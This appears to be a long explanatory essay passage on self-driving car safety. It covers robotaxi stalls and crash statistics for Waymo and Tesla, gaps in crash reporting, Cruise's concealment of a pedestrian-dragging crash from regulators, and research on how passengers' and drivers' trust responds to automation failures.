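Fleet A's advantage depends on its stops being harmless. Suppose a fraction *p* of all stops leads to one further injury, perhaps because another driver runs into the stationary car. Fleet A then injures 1 + 200*p* people per million miles and Fleet B injures 5 + 10*p*. The two rates are equal when *p* is 4/190, or about one stop in 48. If stops are more dangerous than that, Fleet A is both less reliable and less safe.

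This fraction depends on where a car stops and how many others stop with it. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, lists no injuries, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks. The stalled cars were unreliable and a nuisance, but apparently did little harm.

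The power cut of 20 December 2025 was more serious. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Any harm to a patient from the ambulance delay would not appear in crash rates, the usual measure of a fleet's safety.

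The cars could handle traffic lights without power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind.

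A rough calculation shows how quickly that can happen. The numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After 10 minutes it holds 600 requests, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. It may block the cars behind it, even if they need no help.

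In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith questions whether such a stop counts as failing safely. A Level 4 car that cannot continue must reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that if the car just pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better classification. He wants the definition to set a minimum for what a car must achieve. Pulling over can also be unsafe. In 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian while moving to the side of the road after a collision.

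Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could stop moving during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo has since changed its software so that cars have information about regional power cuts and can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should prevent many unnecessary stops, but it also removes some of the human checks that might catch a mistake.

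Floods have exposed the same trade-off. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and restricted where and when they could drive in such weather. During a storm on 18 November, another Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting onto Oak Street in San Francisco and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). There is no evidence that the recall led to this stop, and the April problem concerned faster roads. Waymo suspended all Bay Area service that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Leveson observes that the best way to enforce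 a safety constraint may be not to operate the system at all, though few organisations can afford to do that for long.

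## How can outsiders tell whether a self-driving car is safe?

Road deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can drive for years before a clean record proves much. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

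Imagine a fleet exactly as deadly as that. Its chance of a death in any one mile, *F*, is 0.0000000109. Its chance of finishing that mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and its chance of finishing *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A clean record becomes good evidence once a fleet this dangerous would rarely achieve it by luck. Kalra and Paddock allowed luck a 5% chance:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

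Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The term is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers.

By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it lies below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Driverless Future, a blog, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the mileage for a fleet with no deaths to 291 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few,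 and proposes a method for fleets with ten fatal crashes or fewer.

In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. But Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, so she expected widespread use to be the true test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

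That total doesn't show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. People have died in crashes involving them, so the formula for a record with no deaths does not apply. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. A researcher would have to decide whether to count such deaths, then apply the same rule to deaths involving human drivers.

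The formula also assumes that *F* stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so they covered about 17 million a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a software version used for two months would drive 34 million miles, an eighth of the distance needed to demonstrate its safety. The August 2025 release that sent cars past stopped school buses followed a long record of safe driving by earlier versions.

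### Waymo's crash record

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It does publish rates for more common outcomes, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts here are calculated from the differences and percentages on its website.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
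|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people never report about 32% of them to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls to about 696 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%.

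Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance could easily have made it one or six. Waymo plots a 95% confidence interval beside each rate to show this uncertainty. For a count of three, the standard interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the figure of 58 for human drivers is right, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%, which is large enough to establish a difference even with so few crashes.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. The difference was much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169. A careful driver can do little about a car coming up from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless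 cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The ratio would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they cause some of these collisions by braking abruptly, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

Because the comparison excludes freeways, it gives no answer about the roads from which California barred Waymo in November 2026.

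### What independent researchers accept and dispute

Waymo's own staff wrote most of the research behind these figures, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The company lets anyone download its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

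The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reports its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Those made up 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo had 64 of them in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

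The two analyses differ more on individual cities. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, but from a small sample. These differences may arise because the analyses measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo's weighting by district may also contribute. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and the same robotaxi crash rate looks better against a higher human rate. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but the exact percentage for a given city is uncertain.

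Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on what anyone tells the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. It still had 86% and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the age of the average car explains little of the advantage. The insurer Swiss Re carried out this study with Waymo, so the study is not fully independent.

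The empty miles that Hubbard pointed out also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure. Across operators, Jang found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had someone in it, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to believe that its cars have fewer violent crashes, even if the injury figures overstate how much safer a passenger is.

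The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who drink and drive. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. The UN's test of a "competent" human presumably excludes these drivers. Waymo says it cannot easily compare its crash rate with that of sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

### Tesla's five million miles

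Tesla's figures look even better than Waymo's. Teslarati, a website that covers the company, reported that in the third quarter of 2021 Tesla recorded one crash for every 4.97 million miles on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The US average was one for every 484,000 miles. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* gave similar numbers for late 2022. Collision Repair Mag and Hareyan's *Tesla’s New Safety Report Shows How Many Times Autopilot Is Safer Than Humans* give figures for the third quarter of 2025.

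| Miles per crash | Tesla with Autopilot | Tesla without Autopilot | US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 4,970,000 | 1,600,000 | 484,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 4,850,000 | 1,400,000 | 652,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 6,360,000 | 993,000 | 702,000 |

These numbers could all be accurate even if Autopilot doesn't make anyone ten times safer. In 2021, Teslas driven without Autopilot went 3.3 times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. Autopilot can account for at most the remaining factor of 3.1, and differences in the kind of road may explain much of that.

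Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 800,000 miles in cities, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers do 95% of their Autopilot miles on highways, they will crash once every 3.3 million miles with Autopilot on. If the average driver does only 30% of their miles on highways, they will crash once every 1.05 million miles. Autopilot would appear to make driving about three times as safe, but the difference would come entirely from where people drove.

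The definition of a crash also matters. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with a federal figure for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, counted only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's apparent safety advantage fell from about ten times to about three. He warned that even this did not mean the system was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. For example, Teslas are newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles.

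Tesla's Autopilot crash figures also depend on the human supervising the system. If the car steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, Tesla records no crash. Drivers can switch the system off before a difficult junction, so the hardest miles may not count as Autopilot miles. If they crash after switching it off, Tesla attributes the crash to Autopilot only if it was on within the five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. The figures therefore measure how a driver and Autopilot perform together on roads where the driver chose to use it, so a robotaxi passenger can't use them to judge how the system would perform alone.

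Tesla has since started reporting statistics for its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), separately from those for Autopilot. FSD is still driver assistance, and Tesla claims that cars using it go seven times as far between crashes as the average driver's car. It has made this claim to regulators too. *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Tesla gave such statistics to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands, and *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a slide with the seven-times figure.

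Newer federal counts show more crashes, although use of the system has also grown. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a commentator critical of Tesla, reports that airbags deployed in 414 off-highway crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, up 186% in a year. Highway crashes rose 160% to 536. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles driven.

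Seven former Tesla workers who labelled video from the company's cars told Reuters that they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their view should be taken seriously because they had watched many failures. But their job was to look at such clips, so they could not judge how rare failures are any better than a passenger who has seen none.

### What companies must report, and what they choose to

The United States has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. It also dropped many trivial incidents. Before the amendment, companies had to report a driverless car scraping its underside on the way into a car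 park. A minor crash now counts only if it causes at least $1,000 in damage.

The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive or how many cars they have. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could count ten police-reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate. Tesla publishes mileage for customers using its driver-assistance system, but this cannot replace a driverless record. Reuters reported that nearly a year after launching in Austin, Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis there, some still with human monitors on board.

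China has no public crash database comparable to NHTSA's. Baidu, which runs one of the largest robotaxi services there, said in late 2025 that its cars averaged about one airbag deployment per 10 million kilometres (6 million miles). Outsiders cannot check this figure against a list of crashes, as they can with Waymo's.

This makes it very hard to test whether more open companies run safer cars. The test requires safety rates from several companies, but outsiders can calculate a rate for driverless driving only for the most open one. Companies with good records have the most to gain by publishing them, so a company that doesn't publish might have a poor record, or it might have driven too little to have a reliable crash rate.

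The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage and reports of traffic violations, sudden stops and blocked emergency vehicles. NHTSA says the order exists to give early warning of defects and was never meant to produce a scorecard. That is fair, but the public has no other national source of data for a scorecard.

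Even reported crashes can be hard to interpret, because the companies write the accounts themselves. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these accounts, then compared the results with the tick-box fields on the same forms. When an airbag deployed, at least 18% of the written accounts did not mention it. The recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Some of the misses may be the model's own errors, but Jang attributes them to how operators frame events.

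Tesla goes further and asks NHTSA to keep details of its crashes confidential. The senators say it is the only company that does so regularly. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject such requests, and the senators asked why the agency had not rejected Tesla's. Journalists have tried to find the missing information themselves. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) does this for deaths.

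Companies have several reasons for withholding data. Tesla told a federal court in 2025 that competitors could use the redacted fields to judge how well each version of its software works. Waymo, though open about its crashes, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in 2022 to keep parts of its permit application secret, including how its cars handle emergencies. Crash videos show people who never agreed to appear in them, and anything a company publishes may be used in a lawsuit. Waymo also points out that raw crash counts mislead, because a growing fleet has more crashes even as its crash rate falls. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument for withholding software designs, but a much weaker one for withholding mileage, which outsiders need to calculate the crash rate and avoid the misreading Waymo describes.

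### The people in the background

A robotaxi's crash record depends partly on its remote staff. Waymo says that its remote workers give the car information but do not drive it, and that an outside auditor found the programme in line with industry practice. But outsiders do not learn from such an audit how many workers there are per car or how often cars send requests for help. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more remote workers, its past record might no longer be a good guide to its safety, as the San Francisco power cut suggests.

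Robotaxi companies rarely disclose how often their cars receive remote help. In November 2023, after reporters had raised the matter, the chief executive of Cruise, which General Motors owned, said that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. Tesla's remote staff can take control of the car. Motorhead found five interventions by them in the latest federal crash reports and questions whether the service is really Level 4.

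Outsiders can also be misled by differences in how companies fill in the federal crash form. For a crash with nobody at the wheel, Waymo reports that the car had no operator, while Cruise reported a remote one. Jang found that selecting crashes with no operator from 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. A researcher who missed this difference could mistake a study of Waymo for a study of the whole industry.

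### Safety cases

Crash statistics come too late for the first passengers, so before launch a company has to rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. In 2020, the standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for safety cases for self-driving vehicles. It lists hazards and design questions that the company must address or show to be irrelevant, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum mileage or pass mark for driving. The company must also choose indicators that will show, once the cars are in service, whether an assumption in the argument was wrong.

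To show that a car behaves safely after a collision, a company might argue that the car detects every collision, works out which part of it was hit, and stays where it is if someone could be trapped underneath. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as track tests with dummies. Millions of uneventful miles would provide almost no evidence, because the situation hardly ever arises.

Similarly, Waymo uses crash statistics to check its performance after release, but says that they do not establish whether a car is "safe enough". It decides that with its safety case before each release. Outsiders can check the statistics but may not be able to check the safety case, because UL 4600 does not require a company to publish it. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the company or its assessor. Regulators can ask for more evidence, but only if the company tells them what happened.

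### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

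More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the DMV the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff planned to play regulators the full video without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA and its statements to journalists.

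The DMV maintained that it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. It then recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

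| Date | Authority | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | Withheld information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine | False report to investigators |

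Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But in its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted filing a false report with intent to influence a federal investigation.

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise said or left out, not for the crash itself. It is less clear why the DMV suspended Cruise's permit. The DMV let Cruise keep driving while the agency believed that the robotaxi had only hit a woman thrown in front of it. It then learned that the car had dragged her and that the company had not said so. The DMV cited both reasons, but because it learned of them at the same time, the timing doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

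A company can lose its permission to run self-driving cars after a bad crash even if it conceals nothing. Arizona suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Cruise also had little goodwill left, since the DMV had made it halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023 after a collision with a fire engine. A full account on 3 October might not have saved Cruise's permit, but it would probably have made the permit easier to get back, because engineers could correct the pull-over software within weeks, while regulators had no quick way to find out whether Cruise's next report would be complete.

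It is less clear how much of the public's loss of trust came from the dragging and how much from the missing footage, because most people heard about both in the same news reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise, citing cost and competition. By then Cruise had not carried passengers in driverless cars for over a year, while Waymo had opened its service to everyone in San Francisco.

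## How does trust change when the car performs well or fails?

Passengers already have an opinion of self-driving cars when they get into a robotaxi, and they revise it as the car drives. Few have looked up a crash rate. Whether they come to trust a reliable car depends on how much they learn from each good ride and how strongly they react when something goes wrong.

Researchers often use Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which divides trust in automation into three layers. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) applies it to cars. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as heavy traffic or the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Kraus et al. explain that people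 form initial learned trust before they use the system, for example from marketing. They then update it with experience, and the result is called dynamic learned trust.

Someone who is wary of machines in general may come to trust a robotaxi after fifty good rides but still feel uneasy in it when it rains. Real passengers describe similar patterns in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). Good rides gradually built their trust, while bad weather and complicated roads lowered it. One passenger sensibly trusted the car more in sunshine because rain would affect its cameras and sensors. But these are recollections, so they don't show how much one good or bad ride changes trust.

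### Failures count for more than successes

Early research on automation found that trust rose and fell with performance, but fell faster than it recovered. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

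Yang and colleagues then ran an experiment with many more failures. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, people chose a picture, received advice from a decision aid, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. The participants then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

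The same mistake by the aid reduced trust more when it led people to a wrong answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points when people had chosen correctly and the wrong advice changed their minds, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and got the answer right. Passengers might similarly lose less trust in a car after a dangerous manoeuvre that happens to hurt nobody.

The experimenters set the aid to be right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After the last trial, trust averaged 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 respectively. A single failure lowered trust by about the same amount in each group, so people trusted the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often. This is good evidence that reliability raises trust, because the experimenters varied reliability directly. But the task was harmless, and nobody would put a car on the road that got 10% of its decisions wrong.

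### Failures in a simulated car

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested 40 people in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation. Participants could watch YouTube while the car drove along a motorway, and they rated their trust aloud eight times during each 15-minute drive. In the last drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive.

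Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who experienced the early failures, trust began to rise within seconds of the second failure ending and recovered fully before the drive ended. They also watched the road more when the car failed and went back to their videos soon afterwards.

Kraus et al. found the same pattern of loss and recovery in two simulator studies. In the first, with 31 people, trust also fell, at least for a while, after a takeover request, even though the car had not malfunctioned and had only reached the limits of what it could handle.

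The type of error also affects trust. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, put 19 students in a moving simulator, where they could raise or lower their trust rating with buttons on the steering wheel. Trust averaged 3.51 out of 5 when an alarm sounded for all four hazards on the route, and 3.18 when no alarms sounded. It was almost unchanged, at 3.44, when there was a false alarm late in the drive. This reaction was reasonable because a missing alarm is usually more dangerous than a false one. During uneventful stretches, students raised their trust more often than they lowered it.

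None of these participants could get hurt, so their quick recovery of trust may not generalise to a passenger whose real car has just swerved towards a lorry.

### An invented example

Suppose that trust runs from 0 to 1, that each good trip closes 5% of the gap between a passenger's current trust and full trust, and that each failure removes 30% of current trust. If *T* is trust before the trip, then:

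After a good trip: *T* + 0.05 × (1 − *T*)

After a failure: 0.7 × *T*

One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56, which is 0.44 below full trust of 1. After *n* good trips this gap is 0.44 × 0.95ⁿ, and trust is back to 0.80 once the gap shrinks to 0.20. The gap is 0.204 after 15 trips and 0.194 after 16, so the passenger needs 16 good trips to make up for one failure.

These numbers are invented, but a 30% loss is close to what Ebinger and colleagues measured. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar loss for a robot on simulated construction tasks, where failures reduced people's current trust by about 26%. After the robot apologised with a sad face, people regained roughly two-fifths of the lost trust, even though its performance had not yet improved.

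The example probably makes trust recover too slowly, at least after harmless failures. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study regained trust in minutes, and in the picture experiment about three pieces of good advice made up for one piece of bad advice. Trust could take much longer to recover after an injury, but researchers can't ethically injure people to test this.

Each good trip seems to add less trust than the one before. In a road test of a Level 1 system, 15 drivers' trust levelled off by the fifth of ten drives (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*).

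If failures come at regular intervals for long enough, the example settles into a cycle.

| One failure in every | Trust just before a failure | Trust just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trips | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 20 trips | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 100 trips | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 trips | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A car that fails once in 1,000 trips is ten times as reliable as one that fails once in 100, but passengers in both reach almost full trust between failures. If real trust works like this, passengers can tell a bad car from a good one from their own experience, but not a good car from an excellent one.

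The example also assumes that a failure reduces trust by the same proportion however many good trips came before it. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) instead proposes a model with running totals of good experience, *α*, and bad experience, *β*. Average trust is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). Each success adds to *α*, and each failure adds a usually larger amount to *β*.

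Suppose a passenger starts with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, which gives trust of 0.80. If a good trip adds 1 to *α* and a failure adds 4.3 to *β*, an immediate failure lowers trust to 0.56. But if the failure comes after 100 good trips, trust falls only from 0.98 to 0.94. Under this model, a company with a long good record could survive a failure that would ruin a newcomer. Ebinger and colleagues found that late failures reduced trust as much as early ones, but one short drive may not be long enough for a good record to protect trust.

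### How people differ

Average trust ratings hide large differences between people. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues gave 70 students two drives in a desktop simulator with Level 3 automation and asked them to rate their trust every 25 seconds. In one group, all eight takeover requests were valid; in another, four were false alarms; and in the third, the car missed four of the eight hazards. A clustering algorithm then sorted the students into three profiles.

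| Profile | Students | General trust in self-driving cars (0–1) | Trust during the drives (0–1) | Pattern during the drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.69 | Trust tended to rise |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.61 | Trust swung with recent events |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Trust stayed low or fell |

The oscillators started with the most general trust, but their trust did not stay steady. Some disbelievers' trust stayed low even when the car performed properly, so better performance might not increase their trust, or might take longer than an hour in a laboratory to do so.

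The profiles partly reflect which version of the car each student experienced, as well as personality. The version was one of the 48 measures the algorithm used, and it alone predicted the profile of 60% of the students. Some students may therefore have been classed as believers because they got the better car. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also identifies three types of people, in a threat-detection task. Researchers choose how many groups this kind of algorithm produces, so the matching number is weaker support than it seems.

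### Emotion and perceived risk

A failure may lower trust partly because it frightens people. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, showed 70 people two videos of real rides. The car drove smoothly in one video, but in the other it couldn't get through a construction zone, its remote team gave it wrong guidance, and it did not clearly explain why it needed help. Trust was about 1.85 points lower on a seven-point scale after the video of the failure.

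The researchers then estimated that confidence, which included feeling secure, accounted for 47% of this difference, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. Each figure comes from a separate model, so they should not be added together. The figure for confidence is also hard to interpret, because feeling secure in a car is nearly the same as trusting it. The second video combined poor driving with poor explanation, so the study cannot show how much of the lost trust was due to unreliability alone.

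Before the videos, some participants heard that self-driving cars crash more than twice as often per mile as human drivers, while others heard about the cars' safety benefits. These messages changed initial trust but had no significant effect on trust after the videos. In *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022), 105 people read much the same messages online, and the messages had no significant effect even on initial trust. But people who then watched a car crash into an overturned lorry trusted self-driving cars less than people who watched cars avoid danger. Seeing how a car performs seems to affect trust more than general claims about self-driving cars, at least for the next few minutes.

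Perceived risk is hard to separate from performance. Ebinger and colleagues gave their drivers a low-risk drive in sunshine, followed by a high-risk drive with heavy rain and half their payment supposedly at stake. Average trust was 5.72 out of 7 in the first drive and 3.77 in the second. Drivers also took control more often in the second drive, about 3.3 times compared with 1.3, and spent less time looking at videos. But the car swerved slightly in the high-risk drive, so they may have been reacting to its driving as well as to the danger.

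### When trust stops drivers from watching

A driver who has never seen a Level 2 system make an error may stop watching for one. Researchers call this complacency, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes it as over-reliance that makes drivers less vigilant and slower to react.

Nkusi and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 45 people, who each made five 25-minute city drives over about two weeks. For 22 of them, the Level 2 system worked almost flawlessly. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive and alerted the driver to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning in both groups. It did not respond to a speed limit sign and drove towards a construction barricade. An attentive driver had nearly six seconds to avoid the barricade.

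| In the final failure | Almost flawless system | System with announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 of 22 | 4 of 23 |
| Hit the barricade | 2 of 22 | 1 of 23 |

People who had used the almost flawless system trusted it more and reacted more slowly, even though the car monitored their gaze and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds. However, this group had reported higher trust before its first drive, and the two groups took part several months apart, so the announced limits may not explain the whole difference. There were too few collisions to compare the groups' collision rates.

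Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on real roads in which drivers using Level 2 systems became more likely over time to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel. In *Under pressure*, which simulated ransomware and a screen failure in the car, drivers who did not take back control had higher trust than those who did. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) cites earlier findings that drivers with more trust watch the road less. However, Ebinger and colleagues note that some studies found no relationship between trust and monitoring. A trust rating also doesn't measure whether someone is able to take over. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that a person can willingly hand over the driving but be unable to resume control.

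Complacency could make a more reliable Level 2 car less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1% of them, which leads to one crash every 100,000 miles. A second system makes such an error only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has stopped paying attention and misses 20%. The second car then crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often as the first.

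A more reliable system makes driving more dangerous overall only if drivers' attention worsens by more than the system improves. In Nkusi and colleagues' experiment, people with the almost flawless system were about twice as likely to come close to a collision. If that ratio held on real roads, a system that made a tenth as many errors would still be much safer overall. The evidence shows that complacency can cancel part of the benefit of reliability, but not that it usually cancels all of it.

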